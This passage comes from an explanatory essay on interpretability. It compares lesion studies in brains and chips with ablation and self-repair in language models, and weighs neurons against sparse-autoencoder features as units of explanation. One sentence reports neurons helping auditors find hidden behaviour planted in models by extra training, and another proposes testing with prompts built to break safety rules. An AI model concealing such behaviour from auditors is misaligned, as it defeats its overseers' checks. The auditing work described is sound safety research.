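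Recovery can also take much longer and leave the circuit changed. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The song was badly disturbed for about two months and then returned precisely, although the circuit's activity had only partly recovered. A recovered behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the original mechanism has recovered.

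Mice can compensate much faster. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember which movement to make and wait before making it. During the wait, neural activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to its normal pattern once the silencing ended. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the wait ended.

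Silencing both sides was the joint lesion needed in the two-part example. It showed that either hemisphere can hold the plan and that the intact one can restore it in the other. Li and colleagues' mice had no time to relearn anything, so this compensation must be part of how the circuit normally works.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Two healthy animals can also produce the same behaviour with differently adjusted circuits, a property called degeneracy. The best-known example is a small group of neurons that controls part of the stomach in crabs and other crustaceans. Three types of neuron fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm.

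Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million three-cell versions of this circuit, each with its own combination of connection strengths and electrical properties. Versions with widely different settings produced rhythms that were almost impossible to tell apart. This result contradicted the common assumption that an animal has to regulate each of these quantities to a specific value.

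*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* collected simulated circuits whose neurons all fired in the same order with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 settings still spanned more than 94% of the values that the simulation allowed. But some combinations may not work, because an unusual value of one setting may need a matching change in another.

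Degeneracy makes it risky to average measurements across animals. Of the two radio circuits that select 589 kHz, one has 200 microhenries and 365 picofarads, and the other has 400 microhenries and 182.5 picofarads. Averaging their parts gives 300 microhenries and about 274 picofarads, but a circuit with those values selects about 555 kHz and would miss the station that both radios receive. Similarly, a model built from the average connection strengths of many animals may not produce the rhythm that every one of them produces.

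Lesion results have the same problem. If half of the animals in a group depend entirely on A and the other half entirely on B, removing A abolishes the behaviour in half of them. The group average is then a 50% loss, although no animal has a 50% loss. Reporting each animal separately would avoid this mistake, but may require many more measurements per animal.

Disturbing a circuit can reveal differences that don't show in its normal activity. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into one neuron of a rhythmic circuit. How much this shifts the rhythm's timing depends on the strengths of the connections, so two circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently. The effect also depends on what is disturbed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models with different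 settings and similar rhythms, and found that they tolerated changes to the connections better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties.

### Self-repair in language models

When an investigator removes part of a language model, the outputs of later layers change, often in a way that hides the effect of the removal. Researchers call this self-repair, although the model's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so it cannot heal or relearn.

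The standard example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to supply "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that fetch information separately, copy "Mary" to the end of the text and are called name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The lead of Mary's score over John's fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

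Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In the terms of the two-part example, this is a negative interaction, so the heads are partly redundant. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were making up for part of the loss.

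To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ranked the heads by how much more damage removing each one did after the name movers were removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, this method scored 0.941, while the best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665. They also proved that measuring the parts of an intact model separately can give identical results for a completely dormant backup and a part that does nothing.

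#### How much of the loss comes back

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much a part adds directly to the score of the right answer. Removing the part should lower the score by at least that much. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the shortfall. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

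In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from a model with 7 billion weights while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the fall in the score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

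Rushing and Nanda instead removed single heads and tested the models on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the loss, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. They argue that partial repair will rarely hide an important part completely, since a few parts matter far more than the rest. But repair can come close to doing so, at least on a narrow task, as it did with the name movers.

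#### Where self-repair comes from

Some self-repair happens because a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before calculating its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow slightly. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head would lower the score to 14.5, but if the rescaling amplifies the rest by 2%, the score becomes 14.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the model has changed what it does.

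Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged across many layers, but warned that the figure is rough. Rescaling seems to matter less in other experiments. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their increased effect.

Self-repair can also appear when a later part normally cancels some of an earlier part's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda's measure counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, although no part has taken over the head's job. They found that small sets of neurons, which varied from text to text, produced much of this effect.

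Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for slightly over half of its verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they turned their signal down in steps and measured the contributions of later parts. Within the normal range of the signal, a later part's contribution $E$ roughly followed a straight line,

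$$E = c + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a reversed one, and $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants for that part. For example, if $c$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1.5, the part lowers the right verdict's score by 1 in normal use and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is neutral. A backup that switched on only after a serious loss would have produced a step instead of a line.

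Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those pushed against it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. In GPT-2 Small's task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also followed a straight line, and all seven pushed against the signal. The evidence is strongest for the true-or-false verdicts, but the researchers chose parts connected with words for truth and falsehood for that task, and both tasks require only a one-word answer. A straight line also doesn't prove opposition in every case, because a later head that did whatever part of a job was left undone would also respond in proportion to the loss.

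Parts commonly oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. The effect was absent early in training and grew stronger later. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and removing the contribution often made the next layer add something similar. But the researchers did not find this pattern in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so it can't be the only cause of self-repair.

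Removing parts of a model can both activate genuine backups and weaken the parts that oppose the answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from a small model, one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress the answer gradually almost stopped doing so.

Some abilities may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched the rest of each model for a replacement. It found no other small circuit that made this distinction, although the ability could still be spread over many weak connections.

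Researchers have not settled why training produces self-repair. An early suggestion was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, because they found self-repair in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers make small improvements to the same developing prediction, so a later layer can make an improvement that an earlier one missed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a theoretical argument that, for data with a hierarchical structure, training tends to spread predictive power over several parts. These explanations are compatible, and researchers have tested them much less than self-repair itself.

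### Why lesions mislead on a chip

The 6502 has almost no way to compensate for a lost transistor. The chip's designers had good reason to leave out spares, because every transistor takes up space on the silicon, and the chip cannot rewire itself when one fails. Many of Jonas and Kording's lesions did no visible harm, probably because the first moments of a game didn't depend on the disabled transistors rather than because others took over.

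The course neuro4ml suggests that removing several transistors at once might have been more informative. Doing so would help less on the chip than in a brain or a language model. If removing one transistor already stops every game, removing a second can't do more damage, so testing pairs would not distinguish a transistor in the clock from one in the decoder. The chip also has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors to test.

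The single lesions measured dependence correctly. The results were misleading because a transistor that passes on a carry has a role only as part of the adder, and an investigator who studies each transistor separately has not identified the adder.

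## Choosing the units: transistors, neurons and features

The function of a transistor on the 6502 depends on its neighbours, even though its clear edges and one simple rule make it seem a natural part to study. For example, a pull-up may hold a wire at 1 unless transistors connect it to ground. If two transistors are in a row, current reaches ground only when both are on, which makes a NAND gate. If they are side by side, either one is enough, which makes a NOR gate.

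| Input A | Input B | Wire in a NAND gate | Wire in a NOR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each transistor does the same thing in both gates, so an investigator with a perfect description of the transistor couldn't tell which gate it was in. The gate is a better unit because its truth table holds wherever the gate appears on the chip.

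For some questions even a gate is too small a unit. When the number in a register rises from 127 to 128, its binary digits change from 01111111 to 10000000, so all eight storage cells switch. When it rises from 128 to 129, only one does. An engineer reads the eight cells together as one number, because comparing them cell by cell would make 127 and 128 seem to have nothing in common.

Nobody has a design document that lists the gates and registers of a trained network. Neurons are the obvious choice of unit, but researchers disagree about whether they are the right one.

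### When a single neuron should mean something

Part of the answer comes from the mathematics of the layer. Suppose that a layer only computes weighted sums, with no function $f$ afterwards. Write $W_1$ for the table of weights leading into the layer and $W_2$ for the table leading out of it. Now rotate the layer's activity with a matrix $R$, and let the next layer undo the rotation with $R^{\mathsf T}$:

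$$W_2R^{\mathsf T}RW_1 = W_2W_1$$

The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but their neurons behave differently. If one neuron in the original tracks an object's size $s$ and another its brightness $b$, after a 45-degree rotation they carry $(s+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-s)/\sqrt2$, so each responds to both size and brightness. Since the outputs are the same, training to reduce errors doesn't favor either version, and a single neuron's tuning curve is a matter of chance.

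A nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately changes this. Suppose $s$ is 1, $b$ is −1, and $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. The original neurons pass on 1 and 0. The rotated neurons have values of 0 and about −1.41, so both pass on 0, and no later layer can recover the fact that the first original neuron was active. We can still reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes, but we can't replace them with arbitrary mixtures.

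A transformer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron in its MLP blocks, which makes those neurons reasonable candidates for units. No such function acts on the individual numbers in the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to mean something.

Pressure to save energy can have a similar effect to a nonlinearity. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) apply this reasoning to brains, where firing uses energy and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Suppose that two unrelated quantities each vary between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. With one neuron for each, total firing averages 1. After a 45-degree rotation, one neuron carries the sum and averages 0.71. The other carries the difference, which ranges from −0.71 to 0.71, so it needs a baseline of 0.71 to avoid negative values and also averages 0.71. The total is now 1.41, which is 41% more firing for the same information.

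The saving depends on the two quantities varying independently. If they always rise and fall together, their difference is zero and needs no baseline, so one neuron can represent both at an average of 0.71. We should expect single neurons to be most meaningful, then, when they represent things that vary independently in the animal's surroundings.

### More features than neurons

Neurons can be hard to interpret even in a network where they can't be freely rotated. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

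The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. In the rotated layer, for example, both neurons respond to size and brightness, even though the layer has two neurons and only two features.

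The simplest case of superposition has three features and two neurons. The activity of two neurons is a point on a plane, so each feature can have its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0) \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The overlap between any two directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. A later layer reads out a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and setting any negative result to zero.

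| Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readouts before the threshold | Readouts after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout is perfect because the threshold removes the interference. When two equally strong features are active, the readout shows only those two, but at half their strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the readout. Three equally strong features cancel out completely.

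This works well if the features are rarely active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. The network can therefore represent a third feature with few errors. If each feature were active half the time, errors would be frequent.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic researchers trained a very small network to store 400 features with only 30 neurons. Larger networks have more room to store extra features this way, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and the overlaps between them can be much smaller than 0.5.

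If a network stores its features this way, studying one neuron at a time is like studying one digit of a register, because each feature involves many neurons, each of which takes part in many features.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. Given the activity $x$ of a layer, the autoencoder calculates a strength $f_i$ for every entry in its dictionary and rebuilds the activity from them:

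$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, while $e_i$ and $c_i$ are the weights and constant that decide when the entry is active. In a common version, training sets all of these numbers to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers hope that if the dictionary is large but only a few entries are active at a time, each entry will match one of the network's features. In the example with three features, a successful autoencoder would represent the activations −0.5 and 0.87 as "feature 2 at strength 1".

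In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* presented a dictionary of over 4,000 features for a layer with 512 neurons. Separate features represented things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

The penalty can also create units that the network doesn't have. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to an arrow of length 1 pointing directly opposite feature 3. Describing this arrow with two entries gives a penalty of 2, while using a new entry for the pair gives a penalty of only 1. If the two features often occur together, training will favour adding the pair to the dictionary. Sparse autoencoders also find plausible features in networks with random weights, so finding such features is weak evidence that the network uses them.

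Reconstructions lose information as well. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing a language model's residual stream at one layer with the best autoencoder's reconstruction typically made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, which could increase the loss. Autoencoders have changed since then, but anyone who analyzes a substitute still has to show that their conclusions apply to the original.

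### The return to neurons

During 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the neurons that matter for a task by using gradients to estimate how a small change to each neuron would alter the output. MLP neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from autoencoders, without training a second network. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons handled individual steps, such as identifying the state from the city.

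Cammarata raised a broader challenge in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier helped find the examples that persuaded many researchers, himself included, that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. He now thinks he and others misread those examples.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes the new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata's team looked at what suppressed the neuron as well as what excited it. They concluded that it detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a fox, a flame and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

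The earlier misreading came partly from the technique Olah had recommended, in which a program adjusts a picture until the neuron responds strongly. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, and the program tended to add whiskers and fur even for neurons that detected something else. The V-shape account is better than "cats and cars" because it predicts how the neuron responds to pictures of other things.

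The other standard example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to retrieve. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination. The team reportedly traced the circuit, removed parts of it, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Both the car and dog circuits can use that information.

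#### Changing the network

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, while keeping the training data and network size the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained network were. If a shortage of neurons had made the original ones hard to interpret, changing the architecture without adding neurons should not have fixed the problem so completely. He attributes the problem to a design whose late layers learned badly, made worse by weak tools for looking at them.

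He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

In a more extreme test that Gao describes, Cammarata cut one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it appears, because curves are common in pictures and superposition helps only with rare features. The tests on whole networks are more relevant, since they include late layers that detect specific objects.

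#### Neurons in language models

Earlier attempts to interpret language model neurons had gone badly. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project he started at OpenAI in the same period, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

He now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, have one main job. A pole is one side of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The share of whole neurons with a single job could be lower, because a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two poles with one job each.

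The estimate also depends on how much weak activity we include and what we count as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. During training, another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches.

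Such a history explains why things that look unrelated share a neuron, but it makes "one job" a flexible standard. In 高's example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers could come to respond to other yellow things, then to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. With enough links, almost any collection could have a sensible history. A stricter test is whether a short description lets someone predict what the neuron will do.

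Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran tests of this kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons that were least active, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. The result shows that the model's predictions depend mostly on the most active expert neurons, although a rise in loss that looks small can still cancel out the gains from a lot of training, as Bushnaq had argued about autoencoders.

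They then sorted each neuron's strong activity into "modes" according to which earlier parts drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron that responds to Colorado has a rare additional mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and other models used these descriptions to predict the neurons' activity. With a description, a model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test for a neuron like the Colorado one, because most random text has nothing to do with Colorado. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would require a more precise description.

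Their simulation test was harder. They removed a neuron, used its description to predict its activity on each token, and substituted the predicted values. For strong activity, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The test resembles Jonas and Kording's proposed standard of knowing a part well enough to build a replacement. But the neighbouring neurons were still the originals. If every neuron ran on predicted values, the errors in each layer would affect the next.

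#### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons cover only what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what they contribute. An MLP block's addition to the residual stream is a sum over its neurons,

$$m = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed list of numbers. The neuron can add more or less of $w_i$, or subtract it, but it always works along the same line. A neuron may therefore respond to a mixed collection of texts and still have a consistent effect.

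One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated until one knows the neuron's effect on the output. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, investigators don't need to reinterpret these outputs at every layer.

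### How many neurons, and on which texts?

Tigges and colleagues tested how few neurons a token needs in only one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured this in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and asked how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The results for ordinary models, without experts, were:

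| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons needed for each token rises steeply as Gemma 3 models grow. The share needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number matters more than the share to someone reading the explanation.

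These figures are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 100 neurons, which covers a much narrower behavior. Those neurons can control the choice between a singular and a plural verb, but it takes far more neurons to keep almost everything about the next prediction unchanged, including its topic, grammar and style. The small circuit is still useful to someone who only wants to understand the choice of verb.

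inneratom-ai also questions how selective the expert neurons really are. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. When a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The study had not yet repeated this check on Tigges and colleagues' model, where the router depends less on which token it receives. In that model, Tigges and colleagues had left one block of neurons untouched because it is active for every token. With that block included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

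The choice of texts may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should help people anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, where unexpected and harmful behaviour is most likely. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on random strings of words, prompts designed to break a model's safety rules, and puzzles whose rule the model has to work out from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

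This objection is hardest to answer for the puzzles. A description like "responds to Colorado" comes from texts in which the neuron was active, so it may also fit similar texts. But if the model learns a made-up rule from its prompt, some neurons may take on roles that no collection of ordinary text would reveal.

#### Where superposition may remain

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes a compromise in which the residual stream uses superposition and the MLP neurons mostly don't. The reasoning is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the residual stream has a greater need for compression. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, about 459,000 in total, which all write to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be perpendicular to each other,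 so many neurons' outputs have to overlap.

The overlaps cause trouble even for someone who has found the right units. An investigator can calculate how strongly one learned feature should affect a later one by comparing the direction the first writes with the direction the second reads. In the example with three features, any two overlap by −0.5, which looks like a connection even if it serves no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many of the calculated connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

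Turner and colleagues argue that neurons are polysemantic and that features are better units. They published two months before Cammarata's essay, so they weren't replying to him. But neurons communicate through the same crowded residual stream, so the connections calculated between them should suffer from interference too.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers more direct evidence against using neurons as units. In the image network AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activity. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could answer that it has the same kind of design problem. Principal components also differ from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

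Cammarata's case against learned features also has a gap, because a feature that responds to a wide range of inputs isn't necessarily false. He reports that autoencoder features respond to a range of inputs several times as wide as the original neurons do, and suggests that the features may be artefacts of the tool. But a feature for French text would respond to a huge range of inputs and could still be exactly what the model uses.

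A direction may not have a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a list of numbers that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the model's activity. Hewitt also trained two lists that each steer the model towards one task but together steer it towards an unrelated one. In an autoencoder, a feature's strength is meant to measure how much of the feature is present, and Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron's output in much the same way. Hewitt searched for lists with these unusual properties, so the experiments show that models can respond like this, but not how often they do in normal use.

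### Describing neurons and explaining a network

Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but thought it changed little about the overall state of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

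Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because Cammarata counts neurons that have a short description and Hilton judges how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. On the 6502, investigators can describe 100% of the transistors, and could also write a true sentence about when each one is on, such as "on when the fourth column of the adder passes on a carry". A list of 3,510 of these sentences would still not explain how the chip adds, because that depends on how the columns of the adder work together.

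*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a similar distinction for individual units. Researchers may say a unit has a single meaning because it responds to a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, or plays one causal role in the model. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the transistor has a very short description, but its role depends on the gate, and the "John" neuron has a consistent effect but responds to a strange collection of inputs.

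Good descriptions of neurons are still a step towards an explanation. When Shone and Dunlap studied how a model recalls facts, they usually had to change many neurons before it got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. An investigator can therefore tell which concepts contribute to an answer, but must still find out how the model combines the right neurons for one question and leaves them out for another.

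Some uses don't require that work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model by increasing or decreasing neurons' contributions, which worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training.

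Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this practical direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now concentrates on studying models at several levels of abstraction and on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting and investigating bad behaviour.

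A full explanation would require grouping neurons into larger units, as engineers group transistors into gates. But unlike chip analysts, researchers who study language models have no list of standard parts to look for, and they can't assume that training produced parts with such clear boundaries.

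## Designed, evolved and trained systems: where modules come from

A system's history is not a reliable guide to whether it has modules, which are groups of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else. The fly's compass evolved, yet researchers could work out how it functions as a fairly self-contained circuit. Programmers can also deliberately scramble a program until its parts are very hard to find. Many people nonetheless explain the difference between a chip and a language model by their origins, saying that engineers build things out of modules while evolution and training produce tangled systems.

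### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect evolution, as well as design, to produce modules. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts each and must often stop to answer the phone. Whenever Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stops, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

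Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. The chances of finishing a whole watch and a ten-part subassembly without interruption are

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies for each watch, but most of them succeed at the first attempt. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives about half of that. If $p$ is the chance of an interruption, the average number of additions it takes to get $n$ in a row without one is

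$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

This comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for all of Hora's subassemblies together. Tempus goes out of business either way.

Simon meant the story as a point about evolution. Complex things appear much sooner if they can form from simpler things that are already stable, so among possible complex forms, hierarchies are "the ones that have the time to evolve". He warned against taking the story's numbers seriously for biology, but his argument runs in the opposite direction from the common explanation.

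The watchmaker argument doesn't apply to trained networks. Training starts with a complete network of random weights and changes them all a little at a time, and engineers can resume an interrupted run from a saved copy. An interrupted network doesn't fall apart as a half-built watch does, so there is no similar reason to expect subassemblies.

### Why weak links help the investigator

Simon also explained why modules make a system easier to study. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperature $T_i$ of cubicle $i$ changes at the rate

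$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is large if cubicles $i$ and $j$ share a partition, small if they share a room wall, and zero if they don't touch.

Suppose two rooms each contain two cubicles separated by a partition, and each cubicle also shares a wall with one cubicle in the other room. The rate $r$ is 1 per hour through a partition and 0.01 through a wall. The cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in one room, and at 16 and 4 in the other. After three hours, cubicles in the same room differ by no more than 0.05 degrees, but the rooms' average temperatures still differ by 9.4 degrees. That gap takes about 200 hours to shrink to 0.2 degrees.

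For the first few hours, an investigator can therefore study one room and ignore the other. After that, the investigator needs only one thermometer per room. Simon stated the general result that subsystems behave almost independently in the short run, and that in the long run each depends on the others only through some overall quantity, such as a room's average temperature.

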